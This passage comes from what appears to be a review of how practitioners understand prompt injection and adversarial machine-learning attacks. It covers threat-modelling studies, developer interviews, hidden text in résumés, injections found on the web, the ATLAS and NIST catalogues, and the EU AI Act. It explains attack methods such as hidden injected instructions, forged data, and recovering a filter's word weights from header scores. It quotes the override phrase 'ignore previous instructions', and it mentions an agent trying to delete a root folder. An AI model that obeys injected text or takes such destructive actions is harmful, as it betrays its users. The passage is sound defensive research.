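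Injections can also be hard to recognise. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that obeys this sentence has fallen for an injection if the user only wanted a summary, but has acted correctly if the user told it to do whatever the document says. A company therefore cannot protect itself with a list of forbidden sentences, because whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user asked for.

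### Threat modelling at a small company

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, published in July 2026, tests how well existing methods find such threats in a real product. The product is a small company's system, which receives emails and PDF attachments from customers and generates market reports for them. It uses language models, which the company rents through Microsoft's cloud, to help process the emails and write the reports.

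The researchers narrowed 337 papers to eight and chose three methods. AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) adapts STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist of six threat types, to assets such as data and models. ADMIn starts from attacks on the data set, the model and the inputs. ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds prompts and pre-trained models to a diagram of the system and draws on public catalogues of attacks. The researchers applied all three themselves and compared the results with ten risks for language model applications listed by OWASP, an organisation of security practitioners.

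| Risk on the OWASP list | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (inputs that exhaust computing resources) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper handling of outputs | No | No | No |
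| Excessive agency (giving the model too much power to act) | No | No | No |
| Leakage of the developer's instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth risk did not apply to this system. AIaaS may have come closer to finding prompt injection than the table suggests, because AIaaS includes evasion, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside input to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. That description fits many prompt injections, but the researchers counted only clear matches.

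The gaps in the lower half of the table are more serious. The damage from an injection depends largely on what happens to the model's output and what the model is allowed to do, and none of the methods covered either.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on six-point scales. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven dimensions, especially for identifying threats specific to generative AI and for the effort it would take. AIaaS and ThreatFinderAI both scored higher than ADMIn for revealing threats the team would otherwise have missed, even though AIaaS was the only method that had not listed prompt injection, which one participant called "a real eye-opener". The researchers suggest that more detailed threat descriptions helped AIaaS, and that one of ADMIn's three main categories, attacks on the model, had little relevance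 to a company that trains no models.

When the researchers asked for the three most valuable threats, participants consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information. They explained that the system handles both untrusted emails and confidential customer data. However, the methods had found threats in only four OWASP categories, so participants were choosing from a short list. Their answers show that these threats made sense to them once pointed out, but not that they would have thought of them on their own.

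All three methods scored lowest on socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and a system work together, as when an employee passes on a flawed report without checking it. The team was rating the methods, so the low scores do not mean that it considered these threats unimportant. Its seven members had read a report but had not used the methods, so they could hardly judge how much effort a method takes.

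### What developers of agents worry about

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*, the largest recent interview study. The developers came from different product teams, had built agents for users and had already worked on the risks. They probably knew more than most, and all worked for one company with an ethics board and its own tools for governing AI.

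Nineteen of the 35 participants raised inaccurate models as a risk, and 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace. Fourteen worried that an agent might leak confidential or personal information. Ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data that an agent can reach, and three mentioned outsiders gaining control of the agent. These counts depend partly on which topics participants discussed, because each had chosen three of eight principles and only one principle was about privacy and security.

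Prompt injection came up only in scattered remarks. One developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from it. Another said that a malicious prompt could let someone tamper with the agent's tools.

Attacks on agents were also hard to tell from accidents, as they had been with evasion. Lee and colleagues' example of an attack on resources is an IT agent that the cybersecurity team flagged for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on the machine, but they mention no attacker. Confusing the two may do less harm with agents than with evasion, because removing the agent's permission to delete files helps against both attacks and accidents. But an engineer who expects only accidents will still underestimate how often the agent will try to delete files.

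Two other interview studies cover red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with practitioners, some of them students, about how they develop their techniques. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers how red teamers in companies and universities test for and reduce harmful content, a much wider subject than injection. Injection also came up when Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security operations staff, but the staff were speaking as users of language models.

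No one appears to have published a study of what developers think prompt injection is, where they think it could enter their products and what they think would stop it. No one seems to have repeated the 2022 drawing exercise with people who build agents, either. The evidence below on practitioners' beliefs therefore comes from studies of related subjects.

### Is conventional security still the wrong answer?

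Practitioners still rely on conventional security. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, September 2026) describes a publicly launched survey completed by more than 300 security professionals. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by security features from AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security.

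In the 2022 interviews, a similar preference went along with confusion about how the attacks worked. The preference is more defensible for agents, because access control limits what an injection can achieve, even though a password does not stop the injection itself. One of Lee and colleagues' participants had an agent that could reach a confidential sales database and Google Search, and made sure that it never used the two together. If a malicious document told this agent to look up the sales figures and send them out in a search query, the system would block the combination even if the model followed the instruction. Nine of the 35 developers used access control of some kind, and 11 filtered the data going into or out of the agent.

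A more specific confusion concerns the analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) says Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. The paper argues that the analogy leads people to overlook multi-stage attacks and to expect a sufficiently accurate filter to fix prompt injection.

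The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar objection in the title of a December 2025 post, "Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)", which *SoK* (2026) cites in its study of possible injections. The objection is sound because a language model has no separate channel for commands. But researchers and officials are the ones who say the mistaken view is common, and no survey has counted how many developers hold it.

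Some attackers also use both conventional attacks and attacks on the model itself. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports that visitors to decoy servers, which appeared to offer language models to anyone on the internet, attacked the server software and tried to bypass the model's restrictions through prompts. These visitors had direct access to the model, so the results reveal little about third parties who plant text elsewhere for a model to read.

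### The whole workflow

Research has moved closer to the view of the practitioners who drew databases and servers but left out the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. It describes making the model itself more robust as the dominant approach and argues that this is not enough on its own. Evtimov and colleagues made much the same argument about Microsoft's systems in 2020.

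Many of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study already build this way. Eight limited which tools the agent could use or how it could use them, and seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions. Fifteen replaced some of the agent's freedom with fixed steps or formats, though mainly to make it predictable. As in the 2022 interviews, some of the protection was therefore a by-product of another aim, and a team may remove it when that aim changes. Teams also face pressure to remove it, since 12 of the developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful.

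Other teams wrote their rules into the prompt. A rule such as "never share customer data with outside tools" then enters the model in the same input as the attacker's text, and the model may follow either. One developer had noticed this and said such constraints were "not really constraints".

### Who is supposed to stop the attack?

In 2020, organisations that rented models often expected the provider to make the models robust. Providers' security features came second in Zeltser's survey, which suggests that providers still matter. But the market-report company's model provider did not decide that the model should process attachments from strangers.

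The developers at IBM more often placed responsibility with others in their organisation. Fifteen of the 35 said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their own job. One called himself "the tech guy" and left the remaining risk to the organisation. One team had to work around a known vulnerability in a tool it depended on because the tool's makers did not consider it a priority. Developers at smaller firms, with fewer teams to pass a problem to, might have mentioned providers more.

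*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers also often leave security to the model itself, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. A typical example of relying on users is an agent that asks for permission before it runs a command. If an injection caused the request, the user's refusal may be the last defence.

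*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this defence works. Its survey covered 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and the paid research platform Prolific in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for opening secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

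Practitioners who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal that the agent also sent a password to a stranger, since that action need not leave any trace in the code.

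Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who reported none). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow tired of requests, but the association barely weakened when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They could not control for other factors, such as the number of requests each developer receives, so the result does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

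Some developers may have had good reason to approve quickly, such as running the agent on an isolated machine. But those who gave their agents more autonomy did not report more safeguards.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) found something similar in an experiment with users of agents. In its basic test, only 8.6% of users noticed the risk, although about three quarters felt sure they could spot problems with AI. People with advanced IT or coding expertise did slightly worse than the others (6.8% against 9.6%). A developer who adds an approval button is therefore relying on users who will probably miss the risk, even if they are developers too.

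### What people have injected so far

OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language model applications, despite a limited number of incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Security professionals in an O'Reilly survey, however, were more concerned about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*).

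Measurements of real attempts partly explain the difference. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and similar contributions.

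Choi and colleagues assume a different attacker, who posts on a website run by an honest operator. Many of the site operators were also trying to protect their content or identify AI visitors. In the full collection, which includes further cases from two other search services, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect data, 3,000 to detect bots and 1,500 to manipulate reputations.

Google examined several versions of the same public archive and found mostly pranks, advice to AI summarisers, search promotion and attempts to keep AI away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, and such a rise from a few cases would mean little. The archive also leaves out most social media and does not cover emails or private documents.

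The injections on the web rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models, which complied at most 8% of the time, and only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. The 2026 survey of agent threats cites benchmarks on which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. Much of the gap probably comes from the attackers' effort, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections on the web, while researchers design attacks to succeed. The low rates therefore apply only to what people currently post and don't show what a determined attacker could do.

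The benchmarks also have gaps. Chang and colleagues describe injections by nine properties with two possible values each, such as whether the user can see the text. There are 144 ways to pair a value of one property with a value of another, and nine benchmarks together leave 13% of these pairs, or about 19, untested. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested 37 real applications and found them more vulnerable than those used in research.

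#### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a motive to influence a model that screens résumés, and can do so without technical skill. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ for text that people cannot see, such as white letters on a white background. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

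The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but the true share could be lower or higher. Manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would reduce the share to 0.9%. The researchers also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed. With a sample of that size, the detectors could still have missed hidden text in up to about 3% of the résumés they passed, so the true share could be close to 4%.

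More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills, made-up experience or phrases from the job advertisement in them. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection and count it as prompt injection. If the term requires the model to follow an attacker's instructions, only about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés qualify, or one in 1,400 of all the résumés examined.

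The rest is closer to evasion with good words, as in the toy spam filter. Applicants add terms that raise their score, but like spammers without test messages, they have to guess which terms work. They were already doing this in 2019, before screening with language models was common. In the data set that goes back that far, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise. Since so few résumés contained instructions, much of the rise probably came from the older trick of adding terms.

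Neil Gong, who co-wrote the study, said in Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that both industry and academia recognise the threat. HireEZ has added the study's two detectors to its products, which supports his claim for one company.

A company that knows about the threat can still miss attacks if it expects only hidden commands. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors found five and seven of the 100. The third found 87 but flagged roughly 9,700 of the 10,000 résumés. The keyword searches of the web would also have missed most of the applicants' hidden text, because they looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

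Attackers can also forge data that an agent trusts, such as a sender's name, so that the agent does what the user asked but with false information. Choi and colleagues tested agents with the best available defences and found that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

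## What has been tried to bring practice and research closer?

In interviews by Mink and colleagues, practitioners' misconceptions about adversarial machine learning went away only after a detailed discussion. Kakkad and colleagues instead let people attempt an attack themselves.

### Learning by attacking

One study used capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles that reveal a hidden piece of text (the flag) when solved. It recruited fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University through posters and a Slack message addressed to security and capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and paid them \$50 each. Ten specialised in information security and two in AI. Fourteen had used a capture-the-flag site before, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning on such a site.

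Both tasks involved a fictional bakery, and students had 15 minutes for each. In the LollyAI task, a text classifier starts with no training data and retrains on every sentence the student types. The student has to raise its confidence above 80% on six test sentences. This demonstrates how much influence users have over a model that learns from them, although it is not an attack. In the chatbot task, the student feeds text to a model that takes customers' orders, until it mistakes the bakery's best-selling cookie for another product. This is a poisoning attack, and in theory an easy one, because the story gives the student access to the training data and full knowledge of the pipeline.

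Twelve students solved the LollyAI task, but none solved the chatbot task, so no student managed to poison a model. Eight of the 15 still said they had enough time for it.

Kakkad and colleagues asked students the same attitude questions before and after the tasks. Afterwards, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. Students' interest in machine learning did not change, and they agreed slightly less that the exercises teach security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the approach engages interest in adversarial machine learning threats.

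Whether the students learned anything is unknown, because nobody tested their knowledge of poisoning before or after the tasks and there was no comparison group. The questionnaire asked whether the tasks had improved their knowledge of AML, but the paper doesn't give the answers. The students also differed from the people who most need the training. They already liked security puzzles, while many of the practitioners who misunderstood attacks were data scientists with no security background.

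Kakkad and colleagues also report that students' field of study was linked to whether they preferred this way of learning, with a p-value of 0.006. The calculation has the same error as those in their survey of professionals. The correct p-value is 0.07, which is not significant.

They propose a new version with several levels of difficulty, hints for beginners and scenarios based on real cases such as Tay. The toy spam filter could serve as an easier level, in which students send junk mail full of office terms and watch the weight on those terms rise. To show what they have learned, students could then read a description of an unfamiliar system and say who would be able to poison it.

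### A shared vocabulary

P11 used the word "backdoor" for malicious code in a Python module, but a researcher would have understood something else. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly because communities use such terms differently. The 2025 edition covers predictive models, such as spam filters, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It defines each attack, gives it a code (for example, NISTAML.022 for evasion), and describes defences and their limits.

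For predictive models, the taxonomy sorts attacks by six capabilities an attacker might have. For the toy spam filter, an engineer could note who has each capability.

| Capability | Who has it | Attack to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Change training data | Anyone whose mail ends up in the training set | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) |
| Choose labels | Users who mark mail as spam or legitimate, including attackers with accounts | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
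| Change inputs | Every sender | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| Send queries | Anyone who can send mail to an account of their own | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), model extraction (NISTAML.031) |
| Change source code | Whoever maintains the libraries | Backdoors planted through code |
| Change the model | Staff, or the supplier of a ready-made model | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |

The table would have helped the practitioners who thought every attack starts with a break-in, because outsiders have four of the six capabilities without breaking in.

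Under data poisoning, the engineer would find a defence from Nelson and colleagues' work on spam. The owner trains the filter with and without a suspicious message, and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy. This could catch messages stuffed with dictionary words, but it would miss those that train the filter to accept mail containing "qzx", because they don't change accuracy on ordinary mail. Vassilev and colleagues warn that cleaning the training data generally works less well against stealthy poisoning.

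The taxonomy's vocabulary can still mislead practitioners. For example, the term for the ability to change inputs is "testing data control", which is much like the wording that may have confused respondents in the 139-person survey. Vassilev and colleagues also let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so someone who fills in the table learns which attacks are possible but not which are worth preventing.

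#### ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, is organised by the attacker's steps instead. It copies the format of ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional attacks that many security teams already know. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 "tactics", which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gathering information or avoiding detection. It lists techniques for achieving each tactic, and also includes defences and case studies.

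In one case study, which closely resembles the toy example, researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter using the scores it left in email headers. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scored each word and labelled a message as spam if the total was too low.

An engineer who read this case would check whether the toy filter attaches scores to the mail it delivers. If it does, an attacker can send three messages mild enough to get through. A message with one term of type a scores 3, one with a and c scores 2, and one with b and c scores 1. From these scores the attacker can calculate that a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and −1, and can work out the rest offline. In ATLAS, reading the scores belongs to "AI Model Access", building the copy to "AI Attack Staging" and sending the disguised spam to "Defense Evasion". The engineer can block the first step by removing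 the scores from the headers. The attacker then has to watch which messages arrive, which takes more test mail.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labelled each technique by the evidence for it, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 version, evasion, poisoning of training data and model extraction are all "Realized", while membership inference and model inversion are only "Feasible". Organisations in Kumar and colleagues' 2020 vote chose those two privacy attacks more often than evasion, but they were judging damage, not likelihood. The labels would give them only a rough guide to likelihood, because a single known incident can be enough for "Realized".

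#### Do companies use them?

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 13 case studies, and by September 2025 there were 33. EC-Council, a company that sells security training, gives a later count of 57.

Companies contribute to MITRE ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their help, including Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Microsoft. The security company Trend Micro submitted a case study of data poisoning against a cloud-hosted model. But a contributor's engineers may never consult the catalogue, and large banks and security vendors are not typical companies. The small company whose team rated three threat modelling methods is better evidence, because the team preferred the tool that draws on public catalogues. Neither the contributions nor the ratings show that companies using ATLAS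 or the NIST taxonomy suffer fewer successful attacks.

### Security routines for machine learning

A catalogue helps only if somebody has the job of consulting it. Many companies have routines for this when they build ordinary software. After the CodeRed worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server in 2001, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws. That effort led to its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks for each stage of building software. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. The products also differed in other ways, so the checks may not fully explain these drops.

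Kumar and colleagues reviewed this lifecycle in 2020 and listed 12 gaps for machine learning. Some of the main gaps have closed much more than others.

| Step | In ordinary software | In machine learning since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of attacks | ATT&CK | ATLAS, since 2021 |
| Testing before release | Automatic checks whenever the code changes | Free attack tools exist, but few practitioners in the interviews and surveys used any |
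| Red teaming | Standard for critical software | Companies employ red teamers for language models |
| Logging and monitoring | Logs go to the security team | Still rare in the interviews and surveys |
| Register of weaknesses | Numbered entries with severity scores | At least one numbered entry |
| Incident response | Isolate the machine and investigate | First rapid response report from ATLAS, but no agreed way to report incidents as of 2024 |
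| Repair | Regular updates | Retraining, which may not remove the weakness |

The lack of an attack catalogue is the gap that has closed most clearly. Kumar and colleagues asked for one, preferably as an extension of MITRE's existing framework, and ATLAS is close to what they described.

Testing has improved less evenly. Tools such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox already existed in 2020, but they mainly covered evasion. Kumar and colleagues wanted them to cover model stealing and privacy attacks too, and to run automatically with each new version of a model. MITRE (2023) released plug-ins that add attacks on AI to Caldera, its program for simulating attackers. Cunningham and Dotter report newer scenarios in which a security team tries prompt injection on its own company's chatbot. Attackers can also use the free tools, and ATLAS marks their use of such published attack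 code as "Realized".

Logging matters because many attacks are visible only as a pattern. A spammer who looks for harmless words with Lowd and Meek's method sends many nearly identical messages, each with a different word added. Each message looks like ordinary email on its own, but if the filter records the sender, score and decision for every message, an analyst can write a rule that detects the series. Kumar and colleagues suggest writing these rules in a common format, so that a rule written at one company can also protect others.

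Kumar and colleagues also wanted researchers to register weaknesses in models as they do for other software, under a number that every affected company can look up. This is possible in principle, since the weakness in Proofpoint's filter has such an entry, listed in Vulners' *CVE 2019 20634*. But a number alone does not help a company much if it cannot scan its own models for the same problem.

The hardest gaps to close concern what to do during an attack. When malicious software infects a computer, staff disconnect the computer and look for other infected machines. A model is harder to disconnect if other systems depend on its output. In the extended toy example, switching off the language recognition model would stop mail from reaching every spam filter that depends on it. Microsoft could take Tay offline, but a company can't simply do without spam filtering.

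Repairing the model is also difficult. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the fault has gone, but retraining the toy filter on similar mail will again give office terms a negative weight, because legitimate mail still contains them. Kumar and colleagues point out that attacks often transfer from one model to another, so a repaired model may keep the same weakness.

### Making protection a legal duty

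Practitioners mostly learned what a project or employer required, so a legal requirement might reach people whom voluntary guidance does not. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

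The Act generally counts systems that screen job applications as high-risk, so it covers the résumé screening in which applicants hide text. It doesn't cover an ordinary spam filter, the example used for most of the attacks here, because that isn't high-risk. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which is broad enough to cover many injections.

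The words "where appropriate" leave room for a company to decide against a robust model because of its cost, as Raff and colleagues recommend for most companies. But the company would need some reason to think its risk is low, and having seen no attacks would be a poor reason if nobody had looked for them.

No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15, so it is not yet known whether it will change what engineers do. Its duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems such as those used in hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The General Data Protection Regulation is a discouraging precedent, because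 it changed little for most practitioners in Boenisch and colleagues' survey.

The quality of compliance will also depend on which attacks assessors choose. Grosse and colleagues connect their survey of 271 practitioners to the Act because it calls for assessments of security and vulnerability. If an assessor allows an attacker 100,000 queries against a model that accepts only ten, the assessment will report a weakness that outsiders cannot exploit that way. Testing only pixel-sized changes may also miss a cropped logo that gets past the model.

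### Changing what researchers study

Grosse and colleagues ask researchers to work on attackers with small query budgets and little control over the training data. In one company they describe, an attacker can reach 1% of the data, which is less than most poisoning papers assume. They also want papers to study models as parts of larger systems and to consider what an attack costs. They found only one model-stealing paper in which the attacker used the model for its intended task and kept the answers. In the others, the attacker sent specially designed queries, which the model's owner might notice.

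They do not want researchers to drop any of the six attacks in the study, because each was possible against at least some of the companies sampled.

Research has moved in this direction, with attacks that need fewer queries and more papers that measure cost, but nobody can say how much of the change is due to such criticism. Nasr and colleagues' study of Gmail's attachment scanner is the best example of what research on whole systems can achieve, because it led to a defence that Google deployed. But few researchers get such access to a company's systems.

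#### The case for strong attackers

Realistic attackers are a poor test of a defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 other defences by designing an attack for each one. If researchers had tested only against the attacks that criminals were using at the time, companies might have come to rely on some of these defences.

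A worst-case result also covers all the weaker cases. Someone who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so the best possible attacks must satisfy

$$\text{success without queries} \;\le\; \text{success with 1,000 queries} \;\le\; \text{success with white-box access}$$

as long as the attackers may change the input in the same ways. If the best white-box attack on a filter succeeds 5% of the time, no attacker with less knowledge can do better, and the owner need not find out how many queries outsiders can send.

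This remains true when attackers' access changes, which can happen even if the model stays the same. Suppose an email company offers accounts only to its own staff, so spammers cannot send test messages. If the company then offers free accounts to the public, spammers can test their messages and, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments, will need to add far fewer words to get past the filter. A security test that assumed attackers could not query the filter is now out of date, but a white-box test is not, because it already assumed they had full knowledge of the model.

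The inequality is much less useful when white-box success is high, as it is for most undefended models. If white-box attacks succeed 95% of the time, an attacker who can't query the model could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. The 95% rate shows that the model needs protection from some attackers, but a company can't use it to decide whether a robust model is worth the lost accuracy. The inequality also doesn't cover attackers who can change the input more than the researchers allowed, such as the phishers who remove a logo.

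Researchers could serve both purposes by testing the same model against several attackers. Suppose a paper reported that an attack succeeds 3% of the time without queries, 20% with 100 queries and 95% with white-box access. A company with a closed model could plan for the 3%, and it would know how much more often the attack would succeed if it let customers send queries or published the model.
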